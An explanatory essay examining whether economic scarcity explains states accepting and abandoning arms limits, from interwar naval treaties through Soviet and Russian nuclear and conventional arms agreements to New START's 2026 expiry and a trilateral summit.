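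Japan's plan to build a few very powerful ships made sense for a navy short of money, but the treaties' limits on the size of ships and guns ruled it out. The treaties therefore constrained Japan even where it did not want to build more ships, and its departure from them does not prove that it had stopped feeling short of money. Dingman thinks the Yamato-class battleships were a waste, and that Japan would have done better to spend more on intelligence and on protecting its merchant ships from submarines.

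Fear for supplies of raw materials is harder to date. In 1936 Japan produced 0.1 percent of the world's crude oil, 1.3 percent of its iron ore and no bauxite (aluminium ore), while the United States produced half of the oil and 31 percent of the iron ore. Japan's empire added very little oil. Grew listed the Dutch East Indies, which had oil, among the places that Japanese expansionists wanted to control, and a campaign there would have needed a strong navy. But Japan had also been short of oil and iron when it signed the treaties of 1922 and 1930. The shortage became urgent only when the United States began to restrict exports in 1940, so it explains the war of 1941 better than it explains Japan's 1934 notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty.

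Japan could probably have found the shipyard space to build more warships, but a long naval race would have depended on steel. Between 1934 and 1937 its yards produced about 13 percent more merchant tonnage than American yards, while its steel output in 1937 was only 12 percent of the American figure.

### Between two decisions

Japan accepted naval limits in April 1930 and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty. The American economy was 13.6 times the size of Japan's in 1930, but the Depression in America and recovery in Japan reduced the ratio to 9.1 by 1934. The ratio then rose as the American economy recovered, reaching about ten in 1936, close to its 1921 level.

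Japan could keep pace with the United States in the 1930s only because Americans spent so little on defence. In 1934 the United States spent about 1 percent of its national product on defence, while Japan spent 6 percent. In a study of military transformation, O'Neil argues that Japan would have ruined its economy trying to keep up if the Americans had spent even at Cold War rates. In July 1940 Congress voted to expand the fleet by about 70 percent, roughly what the Japanese navy's Treaty Faction had feared since the 1920s. Japan's resource constraints had therefore eased much less than its leaders believed and its policy assumed.

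Easier money probably made it possible for Japan to leave, since Takahashi's borrowing began two years before the notice of withdrawal and allowed the navy to expand. But it does not explain why Japan wanted to leave. Katō Kanji had opposed the ratios even when money was short, and by 1934 no cabinet could overrule officers like him any longer. The purge of the Treaty Faction came in the two years before the notice, and the American building programme came in the same year as the notice. The timing supports these two causes better than a change in Japan's wealth, although neither would have had quite the same effect if the treasury had still been as strict as in 1930.

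### Germany's 35 percent

In June 1935 Britain made a separate deal with Germany, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement. Three months earlier Hitler had openly rejected the limits of the 1919 peace treaty, which had left Germany with six old battleships and no submarines. The new agreement allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. Germany could build submarines up to 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to full equality if it thought circumstances required this. The British government hoped to avoid another naval race like the one before 1914, and it judged that it could meet a threat from Japan and still outmatch a German fleet of this size.

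Thirty-five percent of Britain's caps under the Washington and London treaties came to about 420,000 tons, including about 184,000 tons of capital ships and 47,000 tons of aircraft carriers. This was far more than Germany could build quickly, because it had lost many of its skilled naval workers and designers since 1919 and its navy had to compete with the army and air force for steel. The battleship Bismarck took four years to build and entered service only in 1940.

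When war began in September 1939, Germany had five modern ships that counted as capital ships. They totaled 82,000 tons by its declared figures but actually nearer 100,000, a little over half its allowance. Germany had also launched one aircraft carrier, which it never completed. The overall cap therefore did little to restrain German building in the cap's first four years. It helped Britain somewhat by giving the Admiralty a figure to plan against, but it also gave Germany a British endorsement of rearmament that the peace treaty had forbidden.

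Submarines were different because they were smaller and quicker to build, and Germany had 57 by the outbreak of war. In December 1938, as its submarine fleet approached the 45 percent limit, Germany told Britain that it would use its right to equality, so even the submarine limit gave way before it could constrain Germany.

Germany also exceeded the limits on ship size it had accepted in a further agreement with Britain in 1937. It declared the Bismarck and its sister ship, the Tirpitz, at 35,000 tons each, but both displaced more than 41,000. Germany cheated on this limit, which affected the design of its ships, while staying easily within the limit on total tonnage, which it could not yet reach.

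In January 1939 Hitler gave priority to Plan Z, a programme for ten battleships, four aircraft carriers and some 250 submarines by the later 1940s. On any plausible forecast of the British fleet, the planned battleships would have broken the 35 percent limit in the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement. He denounced the agreement on 28 April, four weeks after Britain had promised to defend Poland's independence, complaining that Britain was encircling Germany. The guarantee was the occasion for leaving, but Plan Z would eventually have made the agreement a hindrance.

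Germany abandoned the naval limits because Hitler no longer expected Britain to stay out of his way, although the German fleet was still well below its allowance in large ships. Money and shipyard capacity were still scarce. The navy had begun only two of the new Plan Z battleships when war broke out, and it stopped work on both within weeks to free steel and labour for submarines.

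## Did Soviet and Russian economic decline produce the arms cuts of 1987 to 2010?

The Soviet Union and then Russia signed six major arms treaties with the United States between 1987 and 2010. For most of those years the country's economy was slowing, collapsing or recovering, so these treaties look like the best evidence that scarcity leads states to accept limits. Most Western estimates also put Soviet military spending at a larger share of output than Japan's 7 percent in 1921. But the treaties' requirements differed greatly. The first required Moscow to destroy hundreds of fairly new missiles that it could have kept, while the last allowed it more missiles and bombers than it could maintain.

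### How heavy was the Soviet burden?

Through the 1970s and early 1980s, the published Soviet budget listed 17 to 18 billion roubles a year for defence, even as the economy grew. In *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2003) calculates that the 1980 figure was 2.8 percent of gross national product (GNP), and calls the official account "a transparent lie". He compares the official figure with later and foreign estimates for that year.

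| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget on the basis revealed in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, low and high | 96 to 107 | 15.5% to 17.3% |

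Much of the gap comes from what each figure includes. Two former Soviet officials, Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, later explained that the published budget listed weapons purchases and military research under spending on the national economy, so the defense figure covered mainly the running costs of the armed forces. The 1989 revision added the missing items but still left out others, such as investment in arms factories. Including these would have raised the defense burden for 1989 from 8.6 to 10 percent of GNP.

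The CIA calculated Soviet military spending without using the Soviet budget. Its analysts estimated the quantities of weapons, troops and other items in the Soviet forces, multiplied each by an estimated price and added up the results. William Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of its critics, took the total output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted what civilian users received and treated the rest as weapons. His method magnifies small errors. If the industry produced 100 billion roubles of goods and civilians took 80 billion, a 5 percent error in the civilian figure would change the estimate for weapons by 20 percent.

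Prices complicated estimates of the Soviet defence burden as much as quantities did. The CIA article *Many Burdens of Defense* puts the burden at about 8 percent of GNP in rouble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices, because the relative costs of weapons and civilian goods differed between the Soviet Union and the United States. In 1976 the agency raised its rouble estimate from under 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, attributes about 90 percent of the increase in estimated spending to new information about prices and costs, and very little to finding larger forces. The Soviet armed forces were therefore about as strong as the CIA had thought, but they cost the country more, which should have made limits more attractive to Moscow.

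Estimates of Soviet military spending as a share of the economy still varied widely in the spring of 1989. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* lists 3 percent from the Soviet defence minister, 9 percent from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 15 to 17 percent from American intelligence, and 23 to 25 percent from the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish American pressure group. Harrison later published a document, apparently a secret Soviet report of 1981, with higher rouble figures than any in his table. A colleague had received it as an unsolicited photocopy, so Harrison could not be sure it was genuine.

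Harrison notes that Soviet leaders published false, low military budgets from 1931 to 1933 to influence the Geneva disarmament talks, and he thinks they had the same motive for secrecy after the Second World War. Hiding military spending also hid how badly the Soviet Union needed arms limits, so American negotiators could not judge Soviet weakness from the published accounts alone.

The size of the Soviet defence burden does not explain the timing of the treaties. In the mid-1980s the CIA put it at about 14 percent of GNP, twice the American share, but judged that it had stayed roughly constant since 1965. Growth, however, had slowed, and by 1982 the agency expected the Soviet economy to grow by less than 2 percent a year for the rest of the decade, mainly because it was using labour and capital less and less efficiently. Noren also reports that Soviet weapons purchases had been level since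 1976, although the CIA did not recognise this until 1983. Moscow may therefore have been restraining its arms purchases before President Reagan's military build-up began.

Harrison examines a model, based on Murray Wolfson's work, of how an arms race might break an economy. In the model, the Soviet Union needed a minimum level of investment to keep its factories running, consumption to keep its people loyal, and military strength to deter an attack. If American defence spending rose faster than Soviet output, the three minimums would eventually add up to more than the country could produce, and one would go unmet.

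Harrison doubts that the model fits. Such minimums are rarely sharp, and Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 while still investing in new industry under heavy bombing. Gorbachev also lowered the military minimum in the late 1980s, but the economy still began to collapse in 1990. The money had not run out when he agreed to the first cuts, in the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to Masliukov and Glubokov, real military spending kept rising until 1988–89, after he had signed it.

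### What Gorbachev told the Politburo

Gorbachev made the economic argument in private. In October 1986, a few days before he met Reagan at Reykjavik, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the main goal was to prevent a new stage in the arms race. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* quotes notes by Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, in which Gorbachev warned that the Soviet Union would lose because "that race is already at the limit of our possibilities".

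He sounded different after the summit ended without an agreement. According to the minutes of the Politburo of the CC CPSU (1986) for 14 October, he said the Americans were wrong to think that an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union. He also said that the leadership "should not touch the allocations for defense". Yet in the same speech he regretted the lost agreement because it would have made it easier to speed up the country's social and economic development, which he called the main thing.

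Gorbachev's purpose at each meeting explains part of the contrast. Before the summit he wanted his colleagues to approve concessions on long-held positions, and stressing Soviet weakness helped. Afterwards he had to reassure the same men, including the party secretary for the defence industry, that he had not conceded too much. Neither statement is a neutral account of what the country could afford. Together they suggest that he thought the Soviet Union could keep competing, but only by sacrificing his plans for the civilian economy.

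The new stage he feared was mainly the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, partly in space. A Soviet briefing paper that Holloway reproduces put the Soviet Union four to five years behind in research on space-based defences because its components, such as small, powerful computers and optical systems, were inferior. Extra money could not have removed this material constraint quickly.

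But the same paper forecast no full-scale deployment in space until after 2010. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat such defences cheaply, according to the National Security Archive (2006), which publishes declassified documents. The cheapest Soviet response to SDI was therefore to keep or add missile warheads, yet Gorbachev was offering to cut them. This weakens the view that fear of an expensive arms race in space forced him to make the offer.

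### Cuts in weapons Moscow could have kept

Under the INF Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 ground-launched missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile three-warhead missiles that had entered service only from 1976. Moscow had already paid for the SS-20s and could have kept them for many years, so the treaty's cap of zero was far below the number Moscow could maintain.

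Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the terms of the 1987 INF Treaty to November 1981, when the Pentagon official Richard Perle persuaded Reagan to propose eliminating intermediate-range missiles. In Perkovich's account, a hawkish administration sometimes has to appear interested in arms control to win money for new weapons, and the Soviet agreement six years later came as a surprise. In 1981 the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe to give up. From late 1983 it deployed ground-launched cruise missiles there, along with Pershing II ballistic missiles that could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. Moscow could now remove a serious threat by destroying its SS-20s.

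After Reykjavik, Soviet leaders insisted that any deal on these missiles also include long-range nuclear weapons and limits on SDI. Yegor Ligachev, the party's second most powerful man, told the Politburo that he had considered a separate deal but decided that if they made one, "Europe would slip away". Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987, although SDI continued. The concession improved relations with Western Europe and cleared the way for a treaty, but the missiles the Soviet Union gave up accounted for only a small part of its military spending.

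Money mattered more for conventional forces, which cost far more to maintain. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops, 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* reports that a month later he promised to cut the military budget by 14.2 percent, although his government had never revealed its size. He made these promises almost two years before the conventional forces treaty and required nothing from NATO in return.

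The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and no single country more than 13,300. It set similar limits on the other weapons it covered. The Soviet Union declared about 20,700 tanks in the area when it signed, so it had to give up at least 7,400. NATO declared about 25,000 and had to cut about 5,000. The Soviet army had already moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This was cheaper than destroying them and let the army keep them.

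The CFE treaty's overall cap on Russian tanks stopped being a severe limit within a few years. When the Soviet successor states divided their allowance in 1992, Russia's share was 6,400 tanks in the treaty area, and by the mid-1990s it had only about 5,500 there. The treaty's separate limits on forces near Russia's northern and southern borders were still binding, and Russia objected to them because it was fighting a war in Chechnya, in the south.

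The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, covered strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which the two countries could strike each other directly. In data dated September 1990, the Soviet Union declared 10,271 warheads on 2,500 launchers, and the United States 10,563 on 2,246. The treaty capped each side at 6,000 warheads and 1,600 launchers, so each had to cut its warheads by more than 40 percent. It also cut the SS-18s, the largest Soviet land-based missiles, from 308 to 154. The Soviet Union was still building new strategic missiles in 1991, so without the treaty it would have kept far more weapons at that time than the caps allowed.

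By the final deadline in December 2001, Russia had 5,518 warheads on 1,136 launchers by the treaty's count, and the United States had 5,949 on 1,238. The United States was only 51 warheads below the cap, a sign that the limit still constrained the richer country. Russia was further below both the warhead and launcher caps because it was retiring old Soviet missiles much faster than it could replace them.

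### A cap too high for Russia

START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia could not have maintained that many warheads under these rules. Its economy shrank by roughly 40 percent during the 1990s, and most of its warheads were on land-based missiles that the treaty banned. To build back up to the cap, it would have needed several hundred new single-warhead missiles, but in the late 1990s it was producing about ten a year, a rate at which 500 missiles would have taken 50 years.

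A missile with ten warheads costs much less than ten missiles with one warhead each, so START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads took away the cheapest way for a poor country to keep up. The United States had most of its warheads on submarines and bombers and faced no comparable expense. Many members of the Russian parliament disliked the treaty partly for this reason, and parliament did not approve it until April 2000. It never entered into force.

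In 1997 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to seek a further treaty capping warheads at 2,000 to 2,500, which would have spared Russia some of the cost of building up. If only the richer side can afford to build up to a high cap, the poorer side may want a lower one. Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, went further in November 2000 and proposed 1,500 or fewer.

The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of May 2002, or Moscow Treaty, limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. President George W. Bush had announced the previous November that the United States would cut to that range anyway. The treaty had no inspections of its own, and neither side had to destroy the warheads it removed from missiles and bombers. Its upper limit was probably higher than what Russia expected to be able to keep as its Soviet missiles wore out. Of the six treaties, this one best fits Costlow's view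 that arms control ratifies decisions governments have already made.

### Paying to destroy weapons

Getting rid of weapons also costs money. A government has to demolish missile silos, cut the launch tubes out of submarines, make the submarines' reactors safe and dispose of toxic rocket fuel. Russia in the early 1990s had difficulty even paying its soldiers, so a treaty that required it to destroy weapons could be expensive even if it couldn't afford to build new ones.

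In November 1991 the American Congress, at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme later became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. Much of its early work was in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had Soviet strategic weapons when the union broke up. All three agreed to give up the weapons and had sent the last warheads to Russia by November 1996. They received aid and security assurances, and Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power stations.

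By the programme's count, more than 7,600 warheads had been deactivated, more than 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed and 33 missile submarines dismantled across the former Soviet Union by the early 2010s. Separately, the United States agreed in 1993 to buy 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads. Russia diluted the uranium into reactor fuel and earned billions of dollars from weapons it no longer needed.

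Congress approved this money four months after START I was signed, so it did not persuade Moscow to sign. It did help the former Soviet states carry out the treaty's cuts on time. Some critics argued, with some reason, that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons, but the effect was probably small because Russia bought so few strategic missiles in the 1990s. In 2012 the Russian government declined to renew the programme's main agreement, partly on the grounds that it could now pay for the work itself.

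### New START's unequal cuts

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, giving each side until February 2018 to meet three caps. Its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was about 30 percent below the upper limit in the Moscow Treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview* (2011). The first data exchange, dated 5 February 2011 in the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011), shows how differently the caps affected the two countries.

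| | Cap | US, 2011 | Russia, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed launchers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 652 | 527 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| All launchers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 779 |

New START required the United States to remove at least 182 launchers and 250 warheads from deployment. Russia had 521 deployed launchers and could have added 179, about a third more. *It's Official* (Collina, 2011) reports that Moscow was already retiring older missiles during the negotiations, while American missiles and bombers could stay in service for decades. *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* (Kristensen, 2011) gives a Russian total of 630 in July 2009, but that figure follows START I's counting rules, so some of the fall to 521 may reflect the different rules.

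Russia was below the limit on deployed launchers but had room for only 13 more deployed warheads. According to *Some New START data released* (2011), it had to eliminate some undeployed launchers to meet the cap of 800 on deployed and undeployed launchers combined. Kristensen thinks that most of these were retired missiles, so Russia's one immediate obligation was to pay for disposing of old equipment.

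Kristensen also found that Russia normally loaded its missiles with as many warheads as they could carry. The United States loaded its missiles only partially and had about 2,290 strategic warheads in reserve. If the treaty ended, the United States could quickly add warheads to existing missiles, but Russia would mostly have to build new missiles first. The caps on deployed weapons did not remove this American advantage.

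The American cuts were easier than the totals suggest. The 882 launchers included 144 bombers, fewer than half of which had a nuclear mission. The rest counted only because they still carried certain equipment. Removing that equipment from about 80 bombers would have achieved nearly half of the required cut of 182 launchers. The total for all launchers also included 50 retired Peacekeeper missiles. Collina argued that the United States could easily finish ahead of schedule.

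The treaty could still affect Russia's forces despite this headroom. In March 2012 Russia was down to 494 deployed launchers and 1,492 warheads, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012). By the spring of 2016 it was back at 521 launchers and had 1,735 deployed warheads, well above the cap that would apply in 2018. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Shows Russian Increases and US Decreases* explains the rise as a temporary effect of replacing old missiles with new ones.

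Russia then reduced its count by the deadline, and both countries declared that they had met the limits (Kristensen, *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect*, 2018). By then the warhead cap limited how many old missiles Russia could keep in service alongside the new ones, but the launcher cap still did not.

Critics said New START was unnecessary because Russia was reducing its forces anyway. Collina replied that the treaty made future American numbers predictable, which gave Moscow the confidence to keep reducing. No document quoted in that exchange shows what Russia would have done without the treaty, but Russia clearly gained from it. The American lead in deployed launchers fell from 361 in 2011 to 125 in 2018, almost entirely because the Americans cut their force. Katō Tomosaburō had expected a similar benefit from a treaty with a richer rival.

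Russia was also not in economic decline in 2010. Its economy had grown by more than 80 percent since 1998, despite a sharp recession in 2009, and its government was planning to spend about 20 trillion roubles on rearmament over the next ten years. It was short of launchers largely because it had built so few in the 1990s, when it was short of money.

### Other explanations for the cuts

American pressure cannot easily explain why Soviet policy changed when it did. Costlow notes that the Reagan administration's approach to arms control changed little between 1983 and 1987, while Soviet politics changed dramatically. Pressure did help shape the INF Treaty, because the missiles in Europe gave Washington something to trade. But SDI prevented an agreement at Reykjavik, because Gorbachev would not accept deep cuts without limits on it. *Geneva to Moscow*, a study of the summits from 1985 to 1988,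 gives weight to the cost of the arms race, which it says was bankrupting vital parts of the Soviet economy. It also stresses Reagan's wish for a world without nuclear weapons and the trust the two leaders built, often against the advice of more hawkish officials.

Gorbachev's political aims explain the timing of the cuts better than economic decline. Growth was already slow in November 1983, when the Soviet Union under Yuri Andropov walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles to protest the American deployments. Gorbachev, who took over in March 1985, proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev rejected a cautious negotiating draft that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, had helped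 write. By December, he was telling colleagues that his generals were "hissing among themselves" about his proposals.

The economy probably helped indirectly, because the party chose Gorbachev partly to revive it. The political scientist Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives another reason a change of leader can matter. Governments sign nothing if they are sure a rival will cheat, but when political upheaval makes them less sure, a treaty with strict inspections becomes worth the risk. In 1986 and 1987 the Americans were uncertain about the new Soviet leaders, and Soviet advisers were studying how far the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan. In line with Vaynman's theory, the INF Treaty had the most intrusive inspections of any Soviet-American arms treaty to that point. The theory does not explain why either side wanted cuts, but it helps explain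 why they came during a period of doubt.

The end of the rivalry explains more of the later cuts than economic decline does. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships. Gorbachev answered with similar cuts a week later, and neither government waited for a treaty. According to Perkovich, the American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet stockpile from about 40,000 to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each today, a cut of close to 90 percent on both sides. The United States could have afforded to keep far more. If poverty had been the main cause, the Russian stockpile should have shrunk much more than the American one.

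In criticising the CIA, William Lee also warned that any treaty would mainly help Moscow, because he believed that the Soviet economy was already at its military limit and only the United States could expand its forces further. His argument would be strong if American governments had intended to build much more, but in the 1990s they preferred to spend less. American defence spending fell from about 6 percent of national output in 1986 to about 3 percent by the end of the 1990s. Most of this saving came from cuts to conventional forces, which the United States would probably have made without a treaty once the Soviet threat had gone.

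Nuclear treaties could even increase American spending. Perkovich writes that presidents usually need military support to get a treaty through the Senate, and that they often gain it by funding weapons the treaty doesn't limit. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, complained that the government was using arms talks "to sandbag the Congress" into spending more. To win votes for New START, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. The cuts in launchers probably saved much less than that over the same decade, although the government would have spent part of the $85 billion anyway.

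## Why did most of those agreements end between 2002 and 2026?

Five of the ten agreements ended in a dispute between 2002 and 2026: the ABM Treaty, START II, the CFE treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. If governments accept limits because they cannot afford to exceed them, these agreements should have failed when governments had more money and lasted when they did not. The ABM Treaty partly fits that pattern. New START, the last to end, is the hardest to explain by scarcity, because it lapsed in February 2026 while the United States and Russia were both struggling to build new missiles and the United States was also struggling to build new warheads.

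### The ABM Treaty, from Johnson to Bush

In the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and did not want to pay for a race in missile defences too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* says he also feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences without getting Soviet limits in return. In January 1967 he warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a letter that Perkovich quotes, that such a race would impose "colossal costs" on both countries without making them much safer. Many scientists doubted the defences would work. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued in Scientific American in 1968 that an attacker could defeat them cheaply, for example with decoys.

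Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, did want missile defences. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, thought that the American lead in electronics and computing would eventually let the United States build a far better system than the Soviet Union could. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 over its first phase that August, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than the two sites in that phase. They then began to favour a strict cap, because it would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would fund. The United States proposed very low limits in April 1970, and the Soviet negotiators accepted them in principle.

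Laird and Packard had welcomed a cap when money was short, but within months, before anyone had signed, they expected more money and tried to escape it. After a Senate debate that summer, it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected missile fields, and in 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The negotiators reduced this to two for one, and Nixon settled for equal numbers because he thought Moscow would accept nothing else.

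They did win two concessions that mattered later. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of defence, but not testing, and it let a party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The Soviet delegates had thought a withdrawal clause unnecessary. Laird and his allies saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready.

By the late 1990s the American federal budget was in surplus, and in 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. President Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty to permit this, but Russia refused, and in December 2001 President Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Congress raised spending on missile defence from under $5 billion in fiscal 2001 to almost $8 billion in 2002. Perkovich notes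 that Russia was complying with the treaty when the United States withdrew. The Soviet Union had earlier broken it by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but had corrected the violation.

The technology was less mature than these votes imply, since American interceptors had hit their targets in only three of five tests when Bush gave notice. Easier money made it possible to leave the treaty, but the United States left mainly to build a different kind of defence. The treaty's rules on the location and type of interceptors were a bigger obstacle than its limit of 100 for defending American territory. By the end of 2017 the United States had only 44 such interceptors, but they were in Alaska and California, where the treaty did not allow them. The treaty would also have ruled out tests of the sea-based and mobile systems that the Bush administration wanted to develop.

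### START II falls with the ABM Treaty

When the Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, it specified that the treaty would take effect only if the United States also approved several 1997 agreements clarifying the ABM Treaty. The Senate never voted on those agreements. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

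Moscow had always treated limits on missile defences as a condition for deep cuts, which was reasonable because the fewer missiles Russia had, the more an American defence might matter. Russia was also poor in 2002, and it had reason to welcome the failure of START II because it avoided the expense of switching to single-warhead missiles. The Sarmat, which Russia designed later, can probably carry up to ten warheads.

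### Russia leaves the conventional forces treaty

The CFE treaty balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with separate limits for each country. Russia ratified it in 2004, but NATO governments refused to do so until Russia withdrew its remaining troops from Georgia and Moldova. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO that year but had never joined the treaty, so it set no limit on allied forces there. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in December 2007, citing NATO's enlargement, the unratified 1999 version and American plans for new bases in eastern Europe.

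Russia's economy had by then grown strongly for eight years, so the timing seems to support the idea that countries leave limits when their economies recover. But Russia was still below its cap on tanks, and it would have resented the limits near its own borders however rich or poor it was.

Russia's final exit, on 7 November 2023, had even less to do with recovered capacity. Its army had lost more than 2,000 tanks in Ukraine, and its factories could not build new ones as fast as they were being lost. The Russian government again cited NATO's enlargement, including Finland's entry that April. NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

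### The missile dispute and China

The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range that the INF Treaty forbade. Russia denied it, and later said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit of 500. Russia also accused the United States of installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire forbidden cruise missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that images of debris in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine.

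China never joined the INF Treaty, and it had built the world's largest force of ground-launched missiles in the range the treaty banned. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that the treaty would have banned more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles if China had been a party. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he cited both Russia and China. Putin had similarly complained in 2007 that many other countries, several of them near Russia, were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have.

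Money had very little to do with the exit from the INF Treaty. Congress had authorised only $58 million in late 2017 to start research on a new American missile, and the United States tested one less than three weeks after the treaty ended. Russia was richer than in 1987, but its missile was not expensive, since it was a ground-launched version of a cruise missile Russia already fired from ships. Perkovich suggests that a country may cheat because the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. If so, adjusting the terms might have saved the treaty, though neither country could have offered the other any limit on China.

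### New START runs out

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia refused to let inspectors back in August 2022, and Putin suspended its participation in February 2023. He said the United States was seeking Russia's strategic defeat in Ukraine and could not expect to inspect air bases it was helping Ukraine attack. He promised Russia would still respect the numerical limits.

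The last Russian figures, for September 2022, were 1,549 deployed warheads and 540 deployed launchers, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Russia was one warhead below the cap of 1,550 but had room for 160 more launchers. American officials became less confident about the warhead count each year. The State Department said that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, and *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports the department's assessment that Russia had "likely exceeded" it at the end of 2025. The department was confident that there had been no large-scale violation.

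In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for another year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Trump declined, calling the treaty badly negotiated, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The next day DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that he hoped the expiry would begin a new era of arms control. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) sets out and supports the two main American objections. The first was that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so the United States would have been binding itself alone. The second was that the treaty did not cover China, whose stockpile the Pentagon estimated at just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024.

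The first complaint has some force, because the Russian offer included no inspections or data exchange. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, points out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) that without agreed definitions each side could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. The complaint about China is a weaker argument against a one-year extension. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told the Senate in testimony quoted by TWZ, a defence news site, that the extension would not interfere with American preparations to respond to China and would stop Russia from quickly adding warheads in the meantime.

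American envoys reportedly reached an informal understanding with Russia in February to stay within the limits for six months and start talks on a new treaty. Those talks did not follow. On 5 August, when the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

### The Shenzhen summit

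On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

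Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. This may mean that China's position is shifting, but Trump told Fox News the same morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons before it would stop building. Trump called this "a hard thing to do". It would cut the American military stockpile of about 3,700 warheads by more than half, to about 1,700, which is still well over twice China's total.

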